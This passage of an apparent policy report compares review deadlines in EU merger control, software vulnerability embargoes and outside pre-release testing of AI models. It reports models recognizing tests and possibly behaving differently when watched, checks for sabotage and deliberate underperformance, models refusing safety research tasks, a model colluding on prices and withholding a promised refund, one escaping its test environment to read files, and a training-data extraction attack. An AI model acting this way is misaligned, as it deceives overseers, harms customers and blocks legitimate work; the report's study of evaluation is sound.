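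Sigma-Aldrich blamed the deadlines, arguing that officials had first asked about research on packaging late in the review, when there was little time to answer. The Commission replied that it had raised packaging a month earlier. It also found that on June 5, 2015, a week before the final submission was due, the company had taken less than two hours to identify iCap as relevant and had decided that same day not to mention it. The Commission saw no sign that Sigma-Aldrich would have acted differently with more time, and these facts seem to support that view.

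However, the deadlines may have made the omission harder to catch. Sigma-Aldrich and Merck claimed that they had disclosed iCap, because its name appeared on one line in each of two versions of a presentation, which they had sent in April among 66 documents totaling 1,185 pages. The Commission answered that a passing mention could not make up for false answers to direct questions, particularly under the tight deadlines of merger control. This resembles the earlier example of a danger hidden in one of 1,000 test transcripts, except that there is no evidence that Sigma-Aldrich padded the file on purpose.

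The emails also suggest that the interests of a company and its staff can differ. Some of the employees who worked on the submission saw iCap as a "trump card" that might help them keep their jobs after the merger. The two companies argued instead that staff wanted the deal to close to get their bonuses and had no reason to hide anything. AI developers have the same difficulty. Even if a company decides to be open with its reviewers, the people who prepare its submission have their own stake in the launch.

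Sigma-Aldrich probably feared losing iCap more than it feared delay. If it had disclosed the project, it would have had to hand it to Honeywell, which bought the divested business. A shorter or fixed-length review would not have changed that motive. Almost a year after the merger's approval, once the omission had come to light, Merck licensed the technology to Honeywell, according to PYMNTS's *Merck KGaA, Sigma-Aldrich accused of misleading EU on merger*. Slaughter and May noted that the Commission could have revoked the approval but only imposed a fine.

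### How many cases the Commission missed

The Commission did not discover the truth through its own review in any of the three cases. It learned about Facebook's account matching from a product announcement and about the other two omissions from outsiders. In the General Electric decision, it called the customer's letter "coincidental" and said it would probably not have found out otherwise. The European Commission's *Commission fines Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million for providing misleading information during Merck takeover* explains that research projects are typically confidential, so officials can learn of them only if the companies are truthful.

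Companies filed several thousand mergers with the Commission between 2004 and 2021. The three fines could mean that misleading statements are rare or that the Commission rarely catches them, and the decisions don't show which. The three cases are also a biased sample, because they all concerned facts that outsiders would eventually see, namely a feature in an app, a turbine for sale and a bottle closure. A company that concealed an internal forecast or an abandoned project would have been much less likely to get caught. A failed safety test that never leaves the developer's servers is more like an internal forecast, because outsiders are unlikely to discover it.

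The fines are also too small to make up for a low chance of discovery. Suppose an honest filing would have led to an in-depth investigation and a four-month delay costing General Electric €40 million (an invented figure). A fine of €52 million would then make concealment unprofitable only if the chance of discovery were above 77%. The law allows fines of up to 1% of a company's annual turnover, so the maximum for General Electric was about €1 billion. With a fine that large, concealment would be unprofitable if the chance of discovery were above 4%. The Commission imposed about a twentieth of the maximum, though it found that General Electric had been negligent rather than dishonest.

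Companies in US merger review have a different reason to hold back evidence, since each damaging document they hand over makes a lawsuit against the deal more likely to succeed. The agency has to convince a judge that the deal is harmful, and some of its best evidence will come from the companies' own files. Drug companies, by contrast, need to supply evidence because they have to convince the FDA that their products are safe and effective. The European Commission falls between the FDA and the US merger agencies, since it must justify a prohibition but can issue one without going to court first.

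Timing agreements are the part of merger review most like voluntary AI testing, because a company agrees to wait longer than the law requires. But the company agrees to avoid a lawsuit, and CAISI cannot threaten a developer with one.

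## Vulnerability embargoes: what deadlines do to software makers

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a system or steal data. Outsiders who find one usually use coordinated disclosure. They tell the software maker privately and publish the details after an embargo, which gives the maker time to write a fix (a patch).

Unlike the deadlines in drug and merger review, an embargo's deadline binds the company, and when it passes, the flaw becomes public instead of the company receiving approval. The company also can't keep the flaw secret, because someone else found it. Studies of embargoes therefore measure how quickly a company acts when another party can expose it, and rarely whether it would have disclosed the flaw unprompted.

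### How long finders wait

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US government-funded group that has handled vulnerability reports since 1988, adopted a 45-day embargo in October 2000. According to Government Technology, it would publish a flaw after 45 days whether or not a patch existed, to balance the public's need to know against software makers' need for time. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a default of 45 days, but the group negotiates dates with makers and may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if fixing it requires changing a technical standard.

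The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) buys software flaws from independent researchers and reports them to the makers. It originally set no deadline for fixes, and by the time it introduced a six-month one, makers had left about 120 of its reports unfixed, some for three years, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*. ZDI later cut the deadline to 120 days, and its *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs from Faulty Patches* credits the cut with helping makers fix flaws faster. Under ZDI's *Disclosure Policy*, customers of its owner, the security company Trend Micro, may receive protective filters as soon as the maker hears of a flaw, so a long embargo puts them at less risk than other users.

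Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in any company's software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it, or seven days if attackers are already using it. Before that, Google's researchers had let makers choose the date for more than a decade. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team also kept finding that attackers already knew about the flaws it reported, so it didn't assume that keeping a flaw secret made it safe.

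In early 2015 Project Zero published flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed in time. After the resulting controversy, it added a 14-day grace period for makers that have already scheduled a patch (MacRumors, *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy*, 2015). Otherwise it has made only ten exceptions in 2,103 cases. The longest, at 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processor chips that many companies had to address together.

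Bug bounty programs, which pay people for reporting flaws, can work quite differently. According to TechTarget, platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd have software makers as their clients, whereas ZDI pays the finder itself. If a program lets the finder publish only with the maker's consent, the maker can extend the embargo indefinitely by withholding consent. CERT/CC advises finders to consider the legal effects of a nondisclosure agreement before they report anything. AI developers use such agreements too. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for defeating GPT-5's biological safeguards offered up to $25,000 and required participants to keep their prompts and findings confidential. This lets the company learn about weaknesses while keeping most of its control over what the public hears.

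### Does publication speed up repairs?

The best-known statistical evidence comes from Arora, Krishnan and colleagues' *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws, and used the same kind of model as Carpenter's drug studies. Once a flaw became public, the chance of a patch at any given moment rose to nearly two and a half times its previous level. Their 2006 conference version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, reported a 137% increase and estimated that immediate disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days.

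Suppose a software maker has a 2% chance of releasing a patch for a flaw on any given day. It will then have patched half of such flaws after about 34 days. If publication raises the daily chance by 137%, to 4.7%, it will have patched half after about 14 days.

The Shape of Code (2016), a software engineering blog, used data released by Arora and colleagues to plot how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched. The curve didn't support the popular belief that publicity produces faster patches. But the plot doesn't account for severity, and Arora and colleagues found that makers patch severe flaws faster. If finders mostly kept the severe flaws private, the public ones would look slow to be patched even if publicity helped. The statistical model therefore deserves more weight, though it can't fully account for why a finder went public. Publicity would look less effective than it is if finders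 went public after losing patience with a slow maker, and more effective than it is if they waited until a patch was nearly ready.

The effect of threatening publication is harder to isolate than the effect of publication itself. Makers responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled, as one would expect if its 45-day deadline sped them up. Arora and colleagues suggest instead that CERT/CC may have had better lines of communication with makers and that its technical analysis was useful to them, but all three explanations could be true.

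*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) gives a theoretical argument for making embargoes short enough to speed up software makers' patches. A maker typically patches later than would be best for society, because its users bear part of the harm from the delay.

Suppose a software maker can finish a patch in 40 days for $4 million or in 80 days for $2 million. While the flaw is secret and unpatched, attacks cost users $100,000 a day, and the maker eventually bears a quarter of that. The patch and the attacks together cost $8 million if the maker takes 40 days and $10 million if it takes 80. But the maker's own costs are $5 million for the fast patch and $4 million for the slow one, so it takes 80 days. If the person who found the flaw promises to publish it on day 40, and publication would triple the daily losses, the slow patch would cost the maker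 $6 million, so it chooses the fast one.

The threat to publish works in this example only if publication at least doubles the losses. If it raises them by less, the maker lets the deadline pass, and its users are worse off than if the finder had stayed silent. The threat also fails if the maker bears only a tenth of the losses, because the slow patch then costs it $3.6 million and the fast one $4.4 million. AI developers may be in that position, since the people harmed may not be their customers. For the threat to work on them, publicity would have to hurt them in some other way, such as by alarming regulators or large customers.

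In the 2008 model, a longer embargo doesn't always produce a better patch. ZDI has had to deal with "placebo" patches, which makers release on time but which don't properly fix the flaw. In 2022 it began giving makers less than the usual 120 days to repair a faulty patch.

### Project Zero's record

Between February 2015 and July 2025, software makers fixed 1,629 of the 1,927 flaws Project Zero counted (85%) within 90 days, and another 238 (12%) during the 14-day grace period that followed. The remaining 60 became public without a patch. Google's figure of 96.9% fixed "under deadline" includes the grace period.

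Software makers vary widely in how quickly they fix flaws. For flaws reported from 2019 to 2021, Schoen (2022) gives an average of 25 days for Linux, 44 for Google, 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft. Schoen, who worked at Project Zero, suspects that Microsoft's monthly patch schedule makes deadlines harder to meet. The overall average fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021.

These numbers are impressive next to the six months that some fixes used to take, and the deadline probably explains part of the improvement. How much is unclear, because Project Zero has no comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline. The average can also change when its researchers choose a different product to study. Project Zero acknowledges that some makers have put its reports ahead of reports that carry no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people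 reported. An AI developer with one strict reviewer and several patient ones might well put the strict reviewer's findings first.

One of Project Zero's rules encourages candor. If a software maker says that a reported flaw is invalid or that it won't fix it, the team publishes the details along with its own assessment of the maker's answer. If the maker admits the problem, the team withholds the details for up to 90 days. This is the reverse of a result-dependent window, because admitting bad news gains the company time. Project Zero says that makers assess its reports much more carefully as a result. From 2019 to 2021, they declined to fix only 14 of 376 flaws. However, the rule depends on the finder already having the evidence. An AI reviewer that relies on the developer to report dangers has nothing to publish if the developer denies them.

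### Three changes to the rules

Project Zero has changed its policy several times and reported some of the results, which makes the changes informal experiments. The first two changes altered when it publishes the technical details.

| When the maker releases a fix | Details public, 2019 rule | Details public, 2020 trial | Details public, rule since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 20, or later at the researcher's discretion | Day 90 | Day 50 |
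| Day 85 | Day 85, or later at the researcher's discretion | Day 90 | Day 115 |
| Day 100, with a grace period | Some time after day 100 | Day 100 | Day 120 |
| No fix expected by day 104 | Day 90 or later | Day 90 | Day 90 |

Under the 2019 rule, if a maker fixed a flaw quickly, Google could publish the details before users had installed the patch. Makers also complained that they couldn't predict when Google would treat a flaw as fixed. Willis (2020), which announced Project Zero's trial of a full 90-day wait, expected the change to solve both problems. Makers would release patches early to give users more time to install them, and could spend the remaining weeks looking for the underlying cause and for similar flaws. To discourage superficial repairs, Google would add the details of an incomplete fix to the existing report without setting a new deadline.

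A year later, Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how long software makers took to develop patches. The makers also still worried that Google would publish vulnerability details before most users had installed the patch.

Schoen's figures look somewhat better, with the average falling from 67 days in 2019 to 54 in 2020. Little of this drop came from Google reporting to different makers, since the average would have fallen only to about 64 days if each group of makers in Schoen's breakdown had kept its 2019 speed. But the number of reports fell by more than half, and Microsoft got slightly slower. The average also stayed low in 2021, after the trial had ended, which would be odd if the trial had caused the drop.

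This is the closest thing in software to a test of a fixed, predictable date that doesn't punish the company for acting early, and it had no clear effect on speed. The software makers' release schedules may have mattered more than the incentive. Willis hoped in 2020 that predictability would make them more forthcoming, but didn't report in 2021 on whether it had.

The 2021 rule gave makers 90 days to write a patch and users 30 days to install it. Willis called this a slight step backward for rapid publication but planned to shorten both periods later, probably starting with 84 and 28 days in 2022. Only one flaw missed its deadline in 2021, compared with an average of nine a year over the previous two years. But Google still allowed 90 days in November 2026. A finder who starts with a generous deadline to win cooperation may have trouble shortening it.

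In July 2025 Google began a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the maker and the product and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that the aim was to close the "upstream patch gap". For example, the maker of a phone's graphics chip may finish a patch months before the phone companies that use the chip pass it on. Early notice lets the phone companies know to ask for the patch.

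Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list last updated on November 3, 2026, has a column for when the first user's device got the fix. The entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 flaws that makers had resolved, so Google can't yet measure most of the gap it wanted to close. Of the 46 flaws whose 90-day deadline had passed, makers had resolved 37 in time and three within the next 14 days. Six (13%) were still open, compared with 3% over the previous decade. One was a Samsung flaw only two days late, and the other five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. With so few cases, the increase may not last, but a public countdown evidently doesn't guarantee a prompt repair, even from Google, which runs it.

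Early notice could still be worth copying in AI. In Dye's model, a developer that stays silent can be mistaken for one with nothing to report. That could no longer happen if a tester announced that it had reported a serious finding to the developer and said when it would publish.

### When AI finds the flaws

All of these periods were set when skilled people found flaws slowly. Google now also has Big Sleep, an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, which joined the early-notice trial in 2025. Project Zero's list doesn't record which flaws AI helped to find, but it does include large batches of reports. The team sent Apple 14 reports on August 25, 2026, and 29 more by October 30, compared with 85 in all of 2019 to 2021. By November 3 Apple had resolved ten of the 43, and ten from the first batch were still unresolved with 20 days left before their deadline.

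An embargo gives a maker the same number of days to fix each flaw, however many are reported at once. A team that needs five days per repair and works on one at a time can finish 18 in 90 days. If it received 43 reports on the first day, it would miss the deadline for 25 of them. Makers do better in practice because they can bundle repairs. Apple, for example, resolved eight of the flaws on October 26. Volunteers have less capacity to meet deadlines. In 2025 the developers of FFmpeg, free video software that many large companies use, objected that Google was sending them AI-found flaws with deadlines and leaving the repairs to unpaid people.

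This seems to call for longer embargoes, but the same technology also makes waiting more dangerous. If attackers can find flaws as easily as Google can, each day of secrecy protects users less. Attackers can also work out a flaw by studying its public patch before the patch reaches users. Schoen examined 75 flaws in open-source web browsers and found that developers posted a patch publicly after nine days on average, but took another 37 days to get it to users. AI that reads code well helps attackers get from patch to flaw faster, and it may also weaken the case for the 30 days that Google leaves for installation.

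No single deadline can satisfy both concerns. Finders would probably help more than a change of deadline would if they ranked their reports by severity, spread them out and supplied a tested patch with each one, since AI can reduce repair work as well as add to it.

### Deadlines in hours

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which took effect in December 2024 and covers most products that contain software, sets deadlines for reporting flaws to the authorities. Makers must have a coordinated disclosure policy by December 2027, but some reporting duties began in September 2026, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix.

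The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so a maker that misses the deadline risks a fine rather than the automatic publication it would face from Project Zero. A researcher's report of a flaw that nobody has exploited doesn't trigger the deadline.

The 24-hour deadline starts when the maker becomes aware of an attack, so a company can avoid having to report by not looking, as Polinsky and Shavell would predict. The Act partly addresses this by requiring makers to test their products regularly, but that requirement doesn't apply until December 2027, 15 months after the reporting duty. The reporting duty is still too new for a useful comparison between how many exploited flaws makers report themselves and how many outsiders discover.

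### Reporting flaws in AI models

Researchers have already used an embargo for a flaw in an AI model. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat one word forever, eventually printed passages it had memorized from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published 90 days later.

They were following a custom from software because AI had no established procedure of its own. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes one, with a standard form for reporting flaws and rules of conduct for the people who look for them. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of harms and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A coordinating center would pass each report to every developer it might concern, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works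 on others.

An embargo would work differently for AI models than for software. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can change it for every user at once, so it doesn't need the 30 days that Google allows for users to install a fix. If the developer has released the model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, so no embargo would be long enough to fix them all. A complete fix may also be impossible. A developer can block one prompt that extracts dangerous biological information, but a reworded prompt may work the next day. In that case, publishing the full details on day 90 would reveal a working attack, so it might be better for the finder to leave out the prompt and publish only that the weakness exists, how serious it is and how the developer responded.

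The coordinating center would make it even harder to decide when to publish. If five developers share a weakness and four repair it within a week, publishing then would expose the fifth, while waiting for the fifth would leave the public uninformed about all of them. Spectre and Meltdown posed the same problem, and even Project Zero waited 216 days to publish.

Embargoes on AI flaws normally begin after release, when outsiders can use the model, so they can't replace a pre-release review. They may still affect what the developer does before release. A developer faces a publication deadline only for flaws that outsiders find, so it gains more by looking first when those outsiders are more capable, more numerous and freer to publish. Nobody seems to have measured whether software makers search their own products harder for this reason, although Project Zero's 12 years of reports would be a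 good place to start.

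## How long outside testers have had with AI models, and what they reported

Before release, outsiders can test an AI model only for as long as its developer lets them. Developers and testers have reported how long some of these tests lasted. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects such statements for models released up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, did the research for it and a person spot-checked the result, so it may contain mistakes. But its entries on the tests that UK AISI and Apollo Research ran on Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's system card.

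### The record from 2024 to 2026

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time | Access and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Tests of autonomy and AI research skill, which ended three days before release |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | METR did most of its reported work in that week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier version of the model |
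| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | METR wrote that it had "only" three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Model access plus OpenAI's answers to a checklist; deliberate underperformance unlikely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Under a week each | UK AISI had an early version |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Preliminary findings ten days after first access |
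| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | The model refused many safety research tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | At least two or three days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | An early version; no sabotage of safety research found |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | Under 12 days | Two early versions; no formal assessment |
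| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days | Two early versions; tests of biological knowledge and risk |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None | Anthropic reportedly declined to submit the model |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | METR | Findings dated 47 days before release | Model access, a questionnaire and an interview; full automation of AI research unlikely |

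These lengths are only roughly comparable. A tester that receives a model seven days before launch may not spend all seven days testing it. Some lengths may also be in working days and others in calendar days, which would explain why OpenAI's system card gives 15 days for o3 and METR's report gives three weeks.

Testers of earlier models seem to have had longer. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023, and its red teamers had versions of GPT-4o for roughly ten weeks before that model came out. But OpenAI recruited these testers to try successive versions during development, so their time isn't directly comparable with METR's. Since late 2024 there has been no clear trend. METR's time rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI's fell from eight days for Opus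 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6. If the eight were calendar days, or about six working days, UK AISI's time halved between two models released ten weeks apart.

Outside testers had uneven access to the Claude models of summer and autumn 2026. UK AISI tested Claude Opus 5's hacking skill and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) before Anthropic released it in July, according to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Less than six weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which did better on almost all of the company's hacking tests. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that UK AISI got no access before the release, although similar US organizations did. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

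METR did test Mythos 5.1. Its findings agreed with Anthropic's view that the model was well below the company's own researchers, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had reported the same agreement about Mythos 5. METR (2026) had recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 by September 23, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the model to November 9. That left Anthropic almost seven weeks to respond, compared with the three days between the end of METR's tests of o1-preview and that model's launch.

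### The tests of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo received early versions of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and 26, 2026, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. In preliminary tests Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. A model may behave well only because it recognizes a test, so Apollo didn't think it could learn much from the good behavior it saw. It would have needed substantial further experiments, which it expected to take a significant amount of time, so it decided against any formal assessment. In the summary it co-wrote for the system card, Apollo warns readers not to treat its testing as evidence either way.

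UK AISI had three working days to test whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it inside the company. Anthropic published the institute's findings, which compare the model with two earlier ones.

| UK AISI's measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being in a test | 11.4% of interactions | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out which of two conversations was a test | 62% of the time | 72% | 80% |
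| Refused safety research tasks | 62% of interactions | 60% | 26% |

The institute found no sabotage by Opus 4.6. It cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the model might sabotage research very rarely, or only when confident of not getting caught. Opus 4.6 may also have recognized tests without saying so, which is another reason for caution. It mentioned tests less often than its predecessors but was better at recognizing them, as the first two rows of the table show. Apollo and the institute used different scenarios and may have had different versions of the model, which could explain why Apollo remarked on frequent mentions despite the 2.3%.

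UK AISI could finish in three days, probably because it had tasks ready and results from older models to compare. But Apollo had learned that its usual kind of test would not answer its question. This fits Charnock and colleagues' argument that evaluators with little time can't design new methods. It is unclear whether 20 business days would have been enough, because Apollo never said how long the experiments would take.

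Short access evidently doesn't prevent a developer from reporting frankly on the little that testers found. Anthropic could have left Apollo out of the Opus 4.6 system card, but it published the inconclusive result in words that Apollo endorsed. It also reported an awkward finding by Andon Labs, which had the model run a simulated vending machine business. Opus 4.6 colluded on prices, and it told a customer that it would send a $3.50 refund, then found reasons not to pay it.

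Brief tests can also lead to improvements. UK AISI told Anthropic that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 refused some requests for help with safety research. None of Anthropic's staff had reported that this hindered their work, but the company reproduced the refusals and tried to reduce them. In Anthropic's own test, the refusal rate fell from around 60% for the earlier models to 14% for Opus 4.6.

### Comparison with 20 business days

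The EU code sets a minimum of 20 business days for "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods." AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, describes the same length as often necessary when the system is substantially novel.

GPT-5 is the only model with a testing time in the table that comes close to the benchmark of 20 business days, leaving aside the US government's review of GPT-5.6. METR first received GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, exactly 20 business days before its release on August 7. But METR shared preliminary results on August 1, and it is unclear whether METR still had access after that. UK AISI had Opus 4.6 for three days, or 15% of the benchmark. METR had o1-preview for six days, including a weekend, which was about a quarter of the benchmark.

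The shortfall doesn't prove that any developer broke the EU code. The code appeared in July 2025, after five of the models in the table, and its word "most" allows exceptions. Another tester may also have had longer with the same model without anyone publishing the dates. Still, the record suggests that developers treat about a week as normal for a government tester, even though Anthropic says it has a framework for complying with the code.

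### Why the same number of days buys less

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on METR's new, harder tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. They found that it doubled roughly every 3.6 months, a pace that would multiply it by ten in a year.

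A tester can run out of suitable tasks at that pace. METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less (*February 2026 progress report*, 2026). When METR measured Opus 4.6 with a nearly exhausted set of tasks, it estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) explains that there were few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. Opus 4.5's time horizon was around five hours, so Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from barely better to more than ten times better. More days with the model would have done little to narrow that range without more long tasks.

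Longer tasks take a lot of labor to build. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Tasks without a checkable answer also need human graders. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff scored the designs and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

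That result also limits how much testers can use AI to compensate for a short testing period. AI is already good at reading transcripts. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. But Apollo was short of good new experiments, and in November 2026 AI was still poor at designing them.

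Test awareness has become more common. Anthropic looks for transcripts in which a model's internal states suggest that it suspected a test and that this suspicion affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the share of such transcripts as 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. If the share keeps rising, more testers may end up in Apollo's position.

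Testers can build tasks, time people on them and write grading rules before they get the model, so a larger budget might help as much as a longer review window. METR is short of staff time as well as access. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that limited capacity can delay measurements of public models or lead METR to skip them. But testers can't prepare for a problem that appears only when testing starts. A contract could extend the window whenever a tester explains why its results are inconclusive, though this would make the launch date less predictable.

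### Broader access to a company

More time is also of limited use if testers can only send a model questions and read its answers. In autumn 2026, METR finished a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Some METR staff had worked on the study for months. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models and its own forecasts, and let it interview staff.

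METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump, but that including Anthropic's unreleased models rules this out. A tester with unlimited time but only a public model would not have had the data on those unreleased models. METR's earlier agreement with Anthropic about Mythos 5.1 could still be correct, since it concerned what one model could do rather than how fast Anthropic was progressing.

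METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered the company rather than a single launch, so candor presumably caused Anthropic little or no delay. Yet the report says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A company can therefore have strong reasons to withhold information from the public even when a review delays nothing.

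The terms of the study limited how much the redactions could mislead readers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that some evidence is missing, so they won't assume there was nothing to report, as investors might in Dye's model. METR had less control over its summary for Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off on it.

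### Late system cards and missing tests

Developers also decide which models get a full set of tests. Anthropic says in its card for Opus 5 that it may skip laborious studies, such as uplift trials, for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. The contents pages of its cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are consistent with this policy. The biology results for Opus 5 are listed under automated tests, while the Mythos 5.1 card has a section on tests that people ran. The policy is a sensible way to save effort if the developer is right about which models advance the frontier, but Anthropic had no uplift trial of Opus 5 to check its judgment against.

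How a developer labels a model can determine whether the public gets a system card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 as an "experimental" release and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Anthropic says it publishes a card with every model release, which at least lets outsiders check for gaps on release day.

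Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 is long, but cheema complains that it reports how often the model acted on a suspicion that it was in a test, with little or no estimate of how much this changed its behavior. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much the 43% figure should lower their confidence in the other safety results. This is one critic's reading, but asking for an estimate is reasonable.

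Disclosing a bad result is stronger evidence of a developer's candor when only the developer knew about it. The Mythos 5.1 card reports that the model exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and said it was reporting it for transparency, but an outside tester had seen it happen, so Anthropic could not count on keeping it quiet.

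### Why access time and good reporting may not go together

Developers choose how long the tests last and may give more time to models that worry them. Checking whether models with longer tests have more complete system cards is therefore an unreliable way to measure how test length affects disclosure.

Suppose model cards for ordinary models include 80% of the important findings after a one-week test and 90% after a three-week test. Cards for risky models include 50% and 60%, because more of the material is sensitive. Longer tests therefore improve reporting by ten percentage points for both kinds of model. Now suppose developers allow three weeks for eight out of ten risky models but only two out of ten ordinary ones. Cards then include an average of 66% of the important findings after a three-week test and 74% after a one-week test, so longer tests appear to make reporting worse.

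The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because a company with an open culture might give testers more time and write fuller cards even if the extra time had no effect on the cards. We also can't assume that riskier models get longer tests. UK AISI had less time with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, and none with Mythos 5.1.

Missing data make the problem worse, because the table mostly includes models whose testing time somebody disclosed. Developers that disclose this are probably more open in other ways too. The comparison can't include the most secretive developers, whether they gave testers two days or two months.

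One way around these problems would be to choose at random, before anyone knows the results, whether a test lasts one week or three. Because so few major models come out each year, such a trial would take a long time to detect anything but a large effect. It would be quicker to have testers write down their conclusions after five business days and again after 20. Comparing the two would show what the testers learned in the extra time, but not whether the extra time made the developer more candid.

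## The 2026 US reviews of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's models

In June 2026 US officials held up two frontier model releases without telling the developers when they could proceed. They forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after launch, and less than two weeks later they asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. President Trump had just signed an executive order that included a time limit, but the limit did little to make either wait predictable.

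### The 30 days in the executive order

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on May 21. Under that draft, developers could have given the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days. He called off the signing hours before, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House adviser, reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI reportedly supported it (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

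Some industry officials had pushed for a 14-day review, according to BGR, a lobbying firm. The order that Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) noted that Politico called the reduction from the draft a victory for the industry. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, considers it a minor victory because the rest of the draft survived almost unchanged.

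The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* incorrectly describes the period as the 30 days before the public release. A developer that gives its partners access four weeks before the public could therefore show the government its model 58 days before the public release.

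"Up to" makes the 30 days a maximum. A developer may offer two days or none, because the scheme is voluntary and the order rules out using it to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order sets no deadline for officials to reach a conclusion, and no procedure if they are still worried on day 30. The scheme covers only models with advanced hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models qualify.

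Agencies had 60 days to work out the details, so the scheme didn't yet exist when the government acted against Anthropic ten days later.

### Eighteen days of export controls

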